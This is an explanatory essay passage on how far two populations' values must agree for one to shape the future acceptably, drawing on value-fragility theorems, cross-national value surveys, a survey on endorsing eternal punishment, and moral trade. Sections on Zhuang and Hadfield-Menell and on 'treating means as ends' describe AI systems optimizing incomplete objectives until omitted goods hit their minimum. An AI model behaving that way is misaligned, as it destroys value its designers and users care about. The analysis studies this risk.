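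The guarantee requires agreement about every feasible future, and one exception can ruin it. Suppose researchers could draw 300 feasible futures at random, describe them to both populations, and find no serious disagreement about any. They could then be 95 percent confident that the populations seriously disagree about no more than 1 percent of feasible futures. But if there are a trillion feasible futures, as many as 10 billion could still be exceptions, and the guarantee can fail if B's favorite future is one of them. Asking about more futures would lower the 1 percent limit but never bring it to zero. Real surveys don't even draw futures at random, since they keep to familiar options.

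Cross and colleagues state this worry as a theorem and prove it. They treat values as a continuous function that scores every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. A machine passes their test if its scores rarely differ from human scores by more than some tolerance. However small the tolerance and however rare the permitted exceptions, some values pass the test and still drive human value to its minimum under unlimited optimization. To construct such values, they start with human values and add a narrow spike at the state people like least, so that the machine scores that state at 1. A second, downward spike elsewhere keeps the machine's scores on the full range from 0 to 1. The spikes can be so narrow that a random check almost never lands on one, but a powerful optimizer will end up at the top of the upward spike.

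For this to happen between two populations, B would have to agree with A about nearly everything and regard A's idea of hell as paradise. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their construction isn't particularly natural. They prove that some values that pass the test are catastrophic, but they don't claim that such values are likely. Estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the values that training might produce. One obvious distribution treats simpler values as more probable, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe the values, and the choice of language can make a catastrophe look almost certain or almost impossible.

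A survey can establish more if researchers also know what form people's values take. If A and B cared about exactly three goods and simply added them up, three numbers from each population would determine how it scored every future, including those nobody has imagined. The bound would then be easy to calculate, but it would depend mostly on the assumption about the form and very little on the survey.

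### One gap in three shapes

Let the three goods be knowledge, friendship and wild nature. A weights them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and B weights them 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25. B divides the resources, and one unit of resources yields one unit of any good.

First, let the value of a future be the product of the three amounts, each raised to the power of its weight, as in Ana's table for music and friendship. The best division gives each good a share equal to its weight, because at that point moving a little from any good to any other no longer helps. So B spends 35 percent on knowledge, 40 percent on friendship and 25 percent on nature. Compared with its own ideal, A keeps

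exp(−KL), where KL = Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights that A and B give to good i. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. In this case it is 0.047, so A loses 4.6 percent of the value. If A divided the resources instead, B would lose 4.5 percent.

Small gaps cause very little loss in this model. If B moved halfway toward A's weights, A's loss would fall to 1.1 percent, about a quarter of what it was. But gaps of the same size can cause different losses. If B agreed with A about friendship but moved 15 points from knowledge to nature, A would lose 6 percent. If B instead moved 15 points from nature to knowledge, A would lose 14 percent, because A wanted only 20 points of nature to begin with.

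Now keep all the weights and make value linear, so that a future is worth the weighted sum of the amounts. B gets 0.4 from each unit it spends on friendship and less from anything else, so it spends everything on friendship. A scores the result at 0.3. It could have had 0.5 by spending everything on knowledge, so it loses 40 percent. (The bound holds, as it must. The two populations' scores differ by at most 0.15, which allows a loss of 0.30, and A loses 0.20.)

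When values are linear, a small change in weights can also cause a large change in the loss. If B's weights were 0.376 for knowledge and 0.374 for friendship, B would spend everything on knowledge and A would lose nothing. If those two weights were swapped, B would spend everything on friendship and A would lose 40 percent. A survey of a few thousand people couldn't reliably distinguish the two cases.

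A third possibility, between these two, is that each good has diminishing returns but the goods still add up, so value is the weighted sum of the square roots of the amounts. The table shows how much A loses under each shape for various weights that B might have.

| B's weights (knowledge, friendship, nature) | How B differs from A | Product | Sum of square roots | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | Reweighting | 2% | 2% | 0% |
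| 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | Changed top priority | 4.6% | 4.7% | 40% |
| 0.60, 0.40, 0 | Omission of nature | 100% | 5.5% | 0% |

Reweighting, a changed top priority and omission are three kinds of gap, and none is always the worst. If B's values omit nature, B leaves no nature, and A loses everything if value is a product. A loses nothing if value is linear, because A would have devoted no resources to nature either. A changed top priority causes a large loss only if value is linear.

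The two populations' values can also differ in shape. Suppose both give knowledge, friendship and nature weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but A's values are a product while B's are linear. B then spends everything on knowledge, and the result has no value to A. If instead A's values are linear and B's are a product, A loses 24 percent. A survey that asked everyone how important each good was would show no gap in either case.

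Real people's values probably have some of each shape. Music can more or less make up for a shortage of painting, but it's hard to see what could make up for having no one conscious to hear it. If so, leaving out one of a few indispensable goods is ruinous, while leaving out any other good is a modest loss. Human populations seem to share the obvious candidates for indispensable goods, though a disagreement about which beings are conscious could in practice amount to leaving one out.

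### Goods that one side leaves out

The formal study of omissions began with AI. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled a person who cares about several things and a robot that knows about only some of them. Their example is a website that recommends articles and videos. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. These four amounts trade off because their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20.

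If the designer specifies only revenue and engagement, the system will push both to about 7.1 and let the others fall as far as they can. If they can't fall below zero, the total is 14.1, and the designer has lost 29 percent of the possible value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a system settles anywhere, it settles where every omitted good is at its minimum, because the system could use up any that remained to get slightly more of something on its list. They also found conditions under which the loss has no limit. Diminishing returns help to bring those conditions about. Each further gain in revenue is worth less to the designer, while each further loss elsewhere hurts more, so a sacrifice that may be worthwhile at first eventually stops being so.

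Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the loss is limitless only if the omitted goods can keep getting worse without limit. His example has two goods, happiness and beauty, and the resources needed for each double with every additional unit. The best balance gives 3.3 of each, for a total of 6.6. Someone who cares only about happiness raises it to 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 in a world that started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 in a poorer world that started with 2 of each. Even in the poorer world, the result is 36 percent below the best possible total.

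Neth therefore replaces the original condition with a more modest one, called Actual Balance. It holds if the present world has more than the minimum of some neglected good and is better than every feasible world that has only the minimum. Optimization that ignores the good must then eventually make things worse than they are now. The condition seems plausible for some things people care about, such as having anybody to love. It is less plausible for something like wild nature, which many people might give up for an enormous improvement in everything else.

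Some safeguards can limit the damage even when the list omits a good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the robot does no harm if it can leave every omitted good at its original level while it improves the rest. A person can also benefit by repeatedly correcting the robot's instructions, provided that the robot is reasonably efficient and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. Similarly, A would have less to fear from B's omissions if A could still object while B was building.

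Marklund and colleagues derive a minimum for how much B would need to know about A's values to avoid a disaster by A's standards, when B is a highly capable AI system. The minimum is the product of two numbers, roughly the information needed to pick out an acceptable outcome and the number of backup outcomes needed because most will turn out to be unreachable. For example, suppose an acceptable average score is 0.5, a system with arbitrary goals scores about 0.01, and any particular outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being reachable. The system then needs at least 2.3 billion bits of information about what people want, or around 290 megabytes.

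This theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes with the same value, but doubt that such grouping would make the problem manageable for a machine. Human populations start with a big advantage, though. People in B have nearly the same kind of brain as people in A, so they don't need to learn A's values from a message and can often guess what A would think of something neither has seen.

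B can also ruin a future by A's standards even if it values everything A values, as long as it also slightly values for its own sake something that A wants only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which an agent gets a small reward for reaching a stepping stone and then never leaves it. Suppose A saves grain only to hold a great festival, which empties the granaries for a century. A festival worth 20 points then yields about 0.2 points a year. B values the festival just as much, but also gets 1 point a year from the sight of full granaries, so it does best by never holding the festival, and A gets nothing. If the granaries took only ten years to refill, the festival would be worth 2 points a year and B would hold it.

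### The same goods at different rates

Much of the mathematics about omissions has little bearing on Americans and Chinese if both care at least somewhat about all the same goods. Neth noted that a set of values can include every good but give some the wrong weight. Cross and colleagues prove a theorem about a similar case, in which an agent always wants more of everything people want but may trade the goods off at different rates than people do.

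Such an agent will never waste resources, because it could always use them to get more of something. It will end up on the frontier, the set of outcomes where getting more of one good means accepting less of another. But it may end up anywhere on the frontier, because every point there is the best one under some set of values that includes all the same goods. In the worst case, people get the point on it that they like least. In the paper's example, an AI restaurant manager cares about both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers, but may still serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

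In the three-goods example, A's least favorite point on the frontier is the one where everything is spent on nature. A would lose 60 percent there if its values were linear, and 68 percent if they were a sum of square roots. These are the largest losses B could cause, whatever its weights, as long as it wants more of all three goods. Such an agent could give A its worst feasible future only if the set of feasible outcomes had an odd shape, which Cross and colleagues call possible but "not terribly natural".

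As with the spike, the theorem shows only that bad cases exist, not how often two populations would trade off the same goods so differently. An entire population that cared about knowledge and friendship and still gave up all of both for more wilderness would be very unusual. But the theorem does show that the loss can be large even when a survey finds that both populations care about all the same things.

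### Linear, bounded and easygoing values

Some people are easier to satisfy than others, and Cross and colleagues show how much this helps when the number of possible outcomes is limited. If A considers 20 out of 100 outcomes perfect, B would have to disagree with A about at least 21 of the 100 before strong optimization by B was certain to produce A's worst outcome. If A considers none perfect, a single disagreement can be enough.

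In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures comes close to the best by its standards, and "fussy" if only a narrow range does. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy, largely because of how value grows with resources.

On a linear view, using twice the resources in the best way produces twice the value. The total view is usually linear. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest unused would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Achieving all of it also depends on how the galaxies are used. If each parcel of resources contributes value separately, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it everywhere. That arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a brief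 moment of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube.

Forethought expects the best arrangement to be far better than almost all others. In wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers, a few cases are enormous and most are small, and the quality of experiences may follow the same pattern. In one preliminary survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Dostoevsky, describing his epilepsy, wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt were worth ten years of life, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that he would have made the trade. This evidence is suggestive at best, because intensity isn't the same as value and nobody has measured the experiences that future minds might have.

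If they're right, the three-goods example was mild, because A considered knowledge only 1.7 times as good as friendship. If A considered its own favorite use of a galaxy 100 times as good as B's favorite, it would lose 99 percent of the galaxy's value when B chose the use. But A would lose nothing if both populations had the same favorite, even if they disagreed about every other use.

On a bounded view, value can't rise above some limit, so extra resources eventually add very little. How easy such a view is to satisfy depends largely on what the limit applies to. Suppose it applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilizations. Humanity can then move the total only a tiny distance along the curve, and a tiny piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. For example, suppose the universe's value is the square root of the number of civilizations like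 ours. (A square root has no upper limit, but the same thing happens on any curve that flattens smoothly.) If there are already a million, one more adds about 0.0005 and half of one adds about 0.00025, so half as much brings half the value, as on a linear view. If only our civilization counted, half of it would bring 71 percent of the value.

Someone could therefore apply the limit only to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask how good and bad things combine, which can change which of two futures ranks higher. Suppose x units of good are worth x/(1 + x), which never quite reaches 1, and x units of bad count as the same amount with a minus sign. A mixed future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and a clean future has 5 units of good and none of bad. If people apply the formula to the good and the bad separately, the mixed future scores 0.91 − 0.5, or 0.41, and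 the clean one scores 0.83. If they subtract the bad from the good first, the mixed future scores 0.90 and the clean one still scores 0.83.

People who count goods and bads separately will be extremely strict about anything bad. Let one unit of good be what a common-sense utopia achieves around a single star, so that this utopia scores 0.5. A civilization that fills all 10²² reachable stars with good lives scores almost 1. But if one of those stars holds something as bad as the single-star utopia is good, the total drops to about 0.5. Between populations that count this way, disagreements about what counts as bad would lose the most value. If B farms animals around one star in conditions that A considers torture, the universe could lose half its value by A's standards.

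People who subtract the bad from the good first can be easygoing, but they have to accept strange results. By their standards, a million galaxies of misery balanced by enough galaxies of happiness would be no better than extinction, and adding one utopia around one star would make the whole future mostly great. If there is also no limit to how bad a future can be, a small chance of a terrible one could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, and extinction would look attractive. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these results implausible and conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong.

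Someone who is unsure which view is right also has to decide how to compare them. Forethought gives an example with one-third confidence in each of three views, two bounded and one linear. Common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on the bounded views and 0.0001 on the linear view, so its average is about 0.53. Averaging this way assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone averaging this way would have had to give linear views less than a billionth of their previous weight, which seems absurd. Forethought prefers methods that give linear views more influence. Under these methods, even a person who finds bounded values more convincing may have to act a lot like someone with linear ones.

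This is a serious argument against complacency about the future in general, but a weaker one about the difference between A and B, because a demanding standard may give both populations very low scores that hardly differ.

The argument also concerns which moral views are plausible, and most people in either country may not hold those views. Someone with linear values should prefer a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Hardly anyone would accept that gamble today, which suggests that most people's present values are bounded at a fairly low level, or that they haven't thought about the question. Reflection might change their minds, perhaps more often in one population than in the other.

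Ordinary survey questions about how important something is can reveal at best the weights of people's values, not their shape. To learn the shape, researchers would have to ask whether a second galaxy of happy people is worth as much as the first, whether any amount of friendship could make up for a world without nature, and how much misery around one star would spoil all the others.

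## How large the measured gap is, and which parts of it could matter

Survey answers give a rough idea of how much weight people put on different goods. Americans and Chinese can look very similar or easy to tell apart, depending on how researchers summarize their answers.

### Three ways to state a gap

Suppose researchers ask large samples of people in populations A and B to rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 10. The average is 5 in A and 6 in B. In both populations the standard deviation is 2, so about two-thirds of people give a rating within 2 points of their own population's average. (These numbers are invented.)

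Researchers most often report such a gap as an effect size, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Here it is 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call medium (0.2 is small and 0.8 is large).

Researchers can also report the overlap, which is the area under both curves when each population's ratings are drawn as a bell curve on the same axis. The curves cross at 5.5, halfway between the averages. About 40 percent of people in B give ratings below that point and about 40 percent of people in A give ratings above it, which adds up to an overlap of 80 percent, even though the effect size counts as medium. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) argues that researchers should report overlap far more often, because more than 90 percent of published findings in psychology describe differences between groups.

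A third measure is the share of all variation that lies between the populations. Variance measures variation as the average squared distance from the mean. If the two samples are equally large, the overall mean is 5.5 and each population's mean is 0.5 away from it, so the variance between the populations is 0.5², or 0.25. The variance within each population is 2², or 4. The total variance is therefore 4.25, and about 6 percent of it lies between the populations.

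Based on the same numbers, nationality adds little to the typical disagreement between two people. Two people picked at random from A will typically give ratings 2.83 points apart (the square root of the average squared difference). If one is from A and the other from B, the typical difference is 3 points, or 6 percent more.

| Difference in averages, in standard deviations | Overlap | Share of variation between the two countries | Extra distance between two foreigners, compared with two compatriots |
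|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 6% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 14% | 15% |
| 1.6 | 42% | 39% | 51% |

### What people in most countries put first

Researchers, including Schwartz and Bardi, had concentrated for years on how values differ across cultures. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Bardi looked for similarities. People rated how important 45 values, such as honesty, wealth and social justice, were as guiding principles in their lives. Schwartz and Bardi grouped these values into ten broader types and compared the rankings of the types from three sets of samples: roughly representative ones from 13 nations, schoolteachers from 56 and college students from 54.

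The rankings were very similar. Benevolence (which includes being helpful, honest and loyal) came first on average in all three sets. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) came next, and power came last in all three. In 83 percent of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or higher with the worldwide ranking.

China fits this pattern a little less well than the United States. The correlation with the worldwide average was 0.75 for Chinese teachers and 0.81 for Chinese students, compared with 0.95 and 0.89 for American teachers and students. These figures don't measure how closely the two countries resemble each other. Given the teachers' figures, the correlation between American and Chinese teachers could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

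American students ranked pleasure and enjoying life third out of ten values and universalism seventh. Students worldwide ranked them the other way around. This might weaken the hope that an American-led future would be especially generous to outsiders, though students are not a cross-section of the country.

The Chinese samples are weak evidence about China today. The closest to a representative sample was a group of 208 factory workers in Shanghai in 1990. The teachers and students answered between 1988 and 1995, and China has changed enormously since then.

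A newer comparison, *On being better than average in values* (2026), gave the same 57-item questionnaire to 361 Americans and 286 Chinese people from an online panel. The Americans had an average age of 45 and 63 percent were women, while the Chinese respondents had an average age of 39 and 49 percent were women. Samples like these can differ in their values for reasons unrelated to nationality. For example, students in the older data cared more about pleasure and excitement than teachers did, and less about security and tradition.

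### How much people in different countries overlap

Hanel, Maio and Manstead used World Values Survey answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries. They grouped people by gender, age, education, income, religion and country, then compared the groups on 22 values and attitudes, including moral views and trust in other people. The average overlap between two groups was above 90 percent. Countries were the least similar kind of group, according to Science Trends' *People from different countries age groups and with different formal education level*, so a typical pair of countries probably overlaps by less than 90 percent.

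For example, Yemenis trusted science more than Americans did by about half a standard deviation, with an overlap of 80 percent. The largest gap among all 1,770 pairs of countries was between India and Libya, at 1.6 standard deviations, with an overlap of 42 percent. Yet people in both countries mostly trusted science, with an average rating of 6.05 out of 10 in India and 8.92 in Libya. Hanel and colleagues therefore also measure the gap as a share of the whole scale. The gap was 37 percent of the scale for India and Libya and 7 percent for the median pair.

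They also found that ordinary readers grossly overestimate differences when a bar chart shows only part of the scale, as many charts in psychology journals do. This may be one reason national differences seem larger than they are.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached a similar conclusion from three datasets that measured values in different ways. The datasets covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. People in different countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values mattered most. They ranked autonomy, relationships and competence high nearly everywhere. Conformity was the exception, and the only kind of value that looked like a good candidate for measuring a culture's shared outlook.

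Fischer and Schwartz tested whether the agreement came from two habits in how people answer surveys, and neither explained the results. People in some countries tend to give higher ratings to everything. People everywhere may also rate themselves by comparison with their neighbors, which would hide real differences between countries. For example, someone who is strict by world standards but relaxed for their village might describe themselves as relaxed.

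Later work estimated how much of the variation in personal values culture accounts for. Among 144,857 workers from 31 language groups, language group accounted for 7 to 17 percent of it. The difference is real but modest, since two people from different groups would typically be only 4 to 10 percent further apart in their values than two people from the same group.

### What this means for Americans and Chinese

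If two Americans differ in their values nearly as much as an American and a Chinese person do, nationality adds little to the disagreement that already exists within each country. An American who fears a future shaped by a randomly chosen Chinese person should then fear a future shaped by a randomly chosen American almost as much.

One reply is that a population doesn't choose one person at random to shape its future. If everybody has a say, individual differences partly cancel out, and each country's policy may end up close to its average. In the tradition example, A's policy would be at 5 and B's at 6, so the policies would differ by as much as the averages do.

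The reply is right about the policies, but it changes less for individual citizens than one might expect. A typical citizen of A is 2 points from A's average and about 2.24 points from B's, which is 12 percent further. Most of the mismatch would therefore exist even if A led.

These comparisons use the distance between two populations' values as a guide to how much value the future would lose, which is unsafe if people's values are linear. The surveys support the narrower claim that nationality poorly predicts what a particular person cares about.

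### A program that can tell them apart

Small differences on single questions can add up to a large difference across a whole questionnaire. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) measured "cultural distance" by applying the third method above to a large set of questions at once, calculating the share of variation that lies between two populations. They did this for each country's distance from the United States and from China. *The "WEIRDEST" Organizations in the World?* explains that the measure can in theory range from 0 to 1. The original version of the measure used World Values Survey data from 2005 and 2010, and *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* recalculated the distances from the United States with data up to 2017.

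In *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025) used answers to up to 189 questions from the same survey. They trained a program on three-quarters of the respondents from two countries, then tested how well it predicted which country each of the others came from. On average, it was right 95.5 percent of the time when one of the countries was the United States and 97.8 percent when one was China, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

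The program's accuracy was at least 93.2 percent in every Chinese pairing and at most 99.3 percent in every American pairing. The American–Chinese pair belongs to both groups, so the program must have correctly sorted between 93.2 and 99.3 percent of Americans and Chinese.

This is consistent with the finding that people in different countries mostly overlap. Suppose a survey has 100 unrelated questions, and on each one the two countries' averages are 0.3 standard deviations apart. The overlap on each question is 88 percent, and guessing nationality from a single answer would be right only 56 percent of the time. A program that combined all 100 answers could be right 93 percent of the time, because nationality shifts many answers slightly in a predictable direction and the program adds up these shifts. Two people from different countries would still be only about 2 percent further apart than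 two people from the same country, because personal differences across the 100 questions would be much larger than the national ones.

Being recognizable is therefore different from having values that would ruin somebody else's future. Doctors could probably identify someone's country from their medical history too, without learning anything about what that person wanted. (Some of the results also fit poorly with common ideas about East and West. By the program's accuracy, the countries closest to China included Spain and Sweden as well as Hong Kong and Taiwan, while Singapore and Peru were among the closest to the United States.)

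A believer in value fragility could still argue that a powerful optimizer acting on a population's average values might respond to all 100 differences at once. The combined loss could then be large if even one of those differences was a value left out entirely rather than weighted differently.

### Which differences could shape a future

Many of the questions that help to tell countries apart have little to do with what a civilization would build. One question in the World Values Survey is about how satisfied people are with their lives, which isn't a value. Another is about whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. That dispute would disappear in a world where machines do all the work, though a belief that women should have lower standing might survive. Belief in God is partly a belief about facts, so people who disagree about it might converge if they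 learned the truth. Trust in science is mostly about how to achieve other goals.

Conformity is a more serious candidate, because Fischer and Schwartz found the clearest sign of national cultures there. A population that wants people to obey and fit in might build a future with much less variety than one that doesn't. But conformity, too, can be valued as a means to other ends. In a poor village that depends on everybody's cooperation, one person who ignores the rules can do a lot of damage, while a rich society can tolerate more eccentrics.

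Two populations can also rank a value equally high and still want different things. Schwartz and Bardi define benevolence, which people rank highest almost everywhere, as concern for people with whom one is in frequent contact. An American and a Chinese person may both put it first and be thinking of entirely different people. The same problem arose with Bob and Sally, who each want good things for themselves and give identical answers. Universalism, which covers strangers, ranks lower but would probably matter more to a civilization deciding what to do with distant galaxies.

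People may also agree on a value but disagree about what counts as acting on it. For *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom which behaviors they associated with particular values. They suspected that countries differ more in these associations than in how important people consider the values, and their first study, with 630 students, found several meaningful differences. If people in two countries associate equality with different behaviors, identical ratings of its importance don't guarantee similar policies. The example of simulated people, whom one population considers conscious and the other doesn't, is a more extreme case.

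### Small minorities and eternal punishment

An average also doesn't show how many people hold extreme views. Suppose population B's average is half a standard deviation above population A's, so that the two overlap by 80 percent. About 1.3 people per thousand in A will score more than three standard deviations above A's average, compared with 6.2 per thousand in B, nearly five times as many. If such people got to shape part of the future, their numbers could matter more than the difference between the averages.

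The desire to punish people forever could make the future terrible. This desire came up in an online discussion of whether a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party would be worse than a Western one. One commenter slightly preferred the Chinese-dominated future, partly because the belief that some people deserve eternal divine punishment is far more common in the West. A researcher who worked on a recent survey replied that the evidence suggested the opposite. About 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents had consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans.

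The survey had 3,082 respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The researchers analyzed the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said that they had answered completely honestly, gave a valid age and didn't badly contradict themselves. Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish evil people forever. The other two were about wanting a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever, and being willing to create one.

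To count as consistent, a respondent had to agree with a statement and meet two other conditions. They had to choose "Forever", the last of 11 options, when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain. They also had to say that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this.

The researchers' full results match the figures in the reply. For creating hell, the researchers found 11 to 14 percent in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Both sets of figures can be right only if China was at the bottom of its group, at about 19 percent, and the United States at the top of its group, at about 14 percent. On the other two statements, the gap between China and the United States was 5 to 9 points.

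If support for hell follows a bell curve, 14 and 19 percent correspond to averages only 0.2 standard deviations apart, with an overlap of 92 percent. The gap is much larger without the consistency tests. On the hell statement alone, 18 to 20 percent agreed in the American and British samples, and 51 to 57 percent agreed in the other four countries. That would be a gap of roughly one standard deviation, which would make the two populations look deeply divided.

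### The dispute over careless answers

In the survey's supplementary tables, a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58 percent of all people deserved unbearable pain forever. A reader who noticed this suspected that the results had been mixed up or that many people had answered at random. The researcher explained that the table included nearly everybody, even people who had failed the attention checks. In the filtered sample, the top quarter of Chinese respondents gave answers of 10 percent or more.

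The reader still had some concern that, if so many Chinese respondents had answered carelessly, those who passed the filter might also be less careful than the Americans. A second researcher replied that somebody who clicked at random would be very unlikely to count as a consistent endorser. A random clicker has a three-in-seven chance of agreeing with the hell statement and a one-in-eleven chance of choosing "Forever", and will almost always put the proportion at 1 percent or more. The chance of all three is about 4 percent, so adding random clickers to a sample where 19 percent endorse hell would lower the figure.

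People who give high answers to everything are a bigger worry, because they would agree with the statement and choose "Forever". The researchers caught some of them by also asking what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives, and removing anybody whose two proportions added up to more than 110 percent. They reported that the share of consistent endorsers changed little when they dropped the attention checks, and that a stricter filter, which left 748 people, made the results only somewhat less punitive.

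This is good evidence that the numbers aren't pure noise, but it doesn't establish a national difference. If the six samples were equally large, each had about 180 people, and a 5-point gap between two samples of that size could easily be due to chance. One service recruited the American and British respondents, and another recruited those in the other four countries. The first service's Americans were also unusually irreligious. Of them, 39 percent were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 percent of Americans recruited through the second service, which is much closer to representative surveys. Support for creating hell rose with religious devotion, so the American figure may be too low. Translation could also have affected the answers, and many respondents may just have wanted to express disapproval of evil people.

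Even if the gap is real, its effect on the future depends on how people make decisions. If each country decided by majority vote and only the consistent endorsers voted for a hell, neither country would create one. If everyone who agreed with the single statement voted for a hell, the Chinese sample would narrowly approve it and the American sample would reject it. If every citizen got an equal share of the galaxies to use as they pleased, then judging by the consistent endorsers, about one in seven Americans and one in five Chinese might create a hell. Most people would regard either outcome as a catastrophe, and most of the harm would happen whichever country led.

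### Questions that surveys rarely ask

Large surveys mostly ask about matters that people already face. *Putting Within-Country Political Differences in (Global) Perspective* compares American Democrats and Republicans with people in 39 countries on eight moral issues: abortion, alcohol, contraception, divorce, extramarital affairs, gambling, homosexuality and premarital sex. People care deeply about these issues, and some answers may reveal broader attitudes to freedom or tradition. But the answers don't show whether people think a digital mind should be able to vote, whether a trillion good lives are better than a billion excellent ones, or whether distant galaxies should be settled or left alone. On some moral views, nearly all of the future's value depends on how questions like these are answered.

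None of the 45 values that Schwartz and Bardi used is about digital minds, population size or space. The closest are "protecting the environment" and "unity with nature", but these are averaged with equality and social justice into a score for universalism. Suppose population A rates equality at 6 and nature at 2, and population B does the reverse. Both average 4, so their universalism scores would show no gap. Yet A might want to fill the galaxies with flourishing people, while B might want to leave them in their natural state.

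Researchers could ask about these things directly, for example by describing a perfect simulation of a happy person and asking whether creating it does any good, or by offering a choice between a settled galaxy and an untouched one. The punishment survey suggests that the results would be hard to interpret, because people who have never thought about a question may give an answer that their later answers don't support. In Pakistan, 51 percent of the filtered sample agreed that people should create hell, 25 percent agreed and also chose "Forever", and only 10.5 percent passed all three tests.

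The similarity found so far is some reason to expect similarity on the missing questions, because people will presumably answer them from values they already have. Someone who cares about strangers may be more willing to care about digital minds. But most people have no settled opinion about digital minds yet, and they may take one from their government, their church or popular films. If that happens separately in the United States and China, a large gap between the two countries could appear on this question within a few years.

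## How far bargaining between value systems would shrink the loss

If two populations end up wanting different things from the galaxies, they could divide the galaxies between them or agree on a use that suits both. How much this would reduce the loss depends mostly on whether they want the same resources and whether each has something to offer the other.

### Trading on moral differences

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that people can trade because their moral views differ, much as children swap packed lunches because their tastes differ. In his example, Victoria is vegetarian because farmed animals suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, doesn't think animals matter, and eats meat mainly because it is convenient. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets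 something they consider much more important.

People on opposite sides of an issue can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if both are overconfident. Suppose each believes that their own campaign is twice as effective as the other side's. Each then thinks the two political donations together would help their own side as much as a single $500 donation to it. Oxfam is still the better choice for both if each thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

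Ord calls the outcome without a deal the default. Nobody has a reason to accept a deal that is worse than the default by their own values. For populations A and B, the default might be an equal division of the galaxies, a war, or total control by whichever population gets there first. The same deal may be much better for A than one of these defaults and much worse than another.

Some choices can't be divided, such as whether to leave the Moon untouched. Ord imagines two people who would achieve more by working together on one project, but who each slightly prefer their own. They could toss a coin, or the one who gets their way could redirect some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers.

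### One galaxy against twenty billion

Forethought describes a trade of this kind between a majority who want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group who hold the total view. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the smaller group takes every other galaxy within reach.

Suppose two groups, A and B, share about 20 billion galaxies, and each owns half of every galaxy unless they bargain. A cares only about the Milky Way. If A's score is the square root of its share of that galaxy, A starts at 0.71. B has linear values, so its score equals its share of all the galaxies, which starts at 0.5. If B trades its half of the Milky Way for A's half of every other galaxy, A's score rises to 1 and B's to 0.99999999995.

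Neither A nor B has changed its views. The deal would also work if B owned much less than half at the start, because A is selling something it has no use for. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes the Forethought essay, envisions most of this bargaining happening before space is widely settled, so the parties would be exchanging claims on galaxies nobody had reached. B could offer something A wants on Earth today in exchange for A's claims.

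Other differences can help in the same way. One population may want benefits soon, for people already alive, while the other doesn't mind waiting. One may want habitable planets and the other beautiful, untouched regions. They may also differ in how they feel about risk, which matters because aliens could already occupy some distant galaxies.

The example assumes that A doesn't mind what B does elsewhere. People who count goods and bads separately would want a say in what happens in all 20 billion galaxies. B might agree to rule out torture, since it would lose little by doing so, but it wouldn't agree to rule out its favorite way of life.

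### When both want everything

Now let both populations have linear values. Each wants to fill every galaxy with its own favorite kind of life, and considers the other's favorite 5 percent as good. If B takes everything, A scores 0.05. If they split the galaxies equally, each scores

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525

The split halves A's loss, from 95 percent to 47.5 percent. Further trade can't benefit both sides, because their two scores add up to 1.05 however they divide the galaxies.

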